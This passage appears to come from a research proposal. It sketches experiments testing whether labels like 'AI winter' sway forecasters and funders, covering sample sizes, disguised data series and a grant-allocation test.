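The participants should include AI researchers, experienced forecasters and people who make funding decisions, because the recession study suggests that a label matters most to those who know the data least. If individual forecasts typically vary by about 20 points around their group's average, a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point effect would require about 340 people per group, or just over 1,000 for three groups. Detecting a 10-point effect would require about 85 per group.

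Many participants would recognize a famous series such as the ImageNet results and remember what happened next. The researchers could avoid this by disguising the series or by generating artificial ones, as Massey and Wu did. Only some of the series should contain a real change of pace at the boundary. Scoring the forecasts against the later results would then show when labels make forecasts better or worse.

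Suppose era names reduce the average forecast error by 2 points when the pace really has changed and increase it by 3 points when it hasn't. Names would then improve forecasts overall only if more than 60% of named eras involve a real change of pace.

Funders need a separate test because their decisions depend on more than a forecast. Researchers could give grant officers and investors the same proposal with one of two short histories of the field. Both histories would report the same events, but only one would use the term "AI winter". The participants would decide how much money to award. People may be bolder with imaginary money than with their own budgets, so a real funding agency would ideally run the test on a small part of its programme.

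Either experiment might understate the effect of labels on people who already know the history of AI. Someone who sees an unmarked chart that dips after 1987 may still think "AI winter". Disguising the data would solve this problem in the forecasting test but not in the funding test, because a funding proposal has to name its field.
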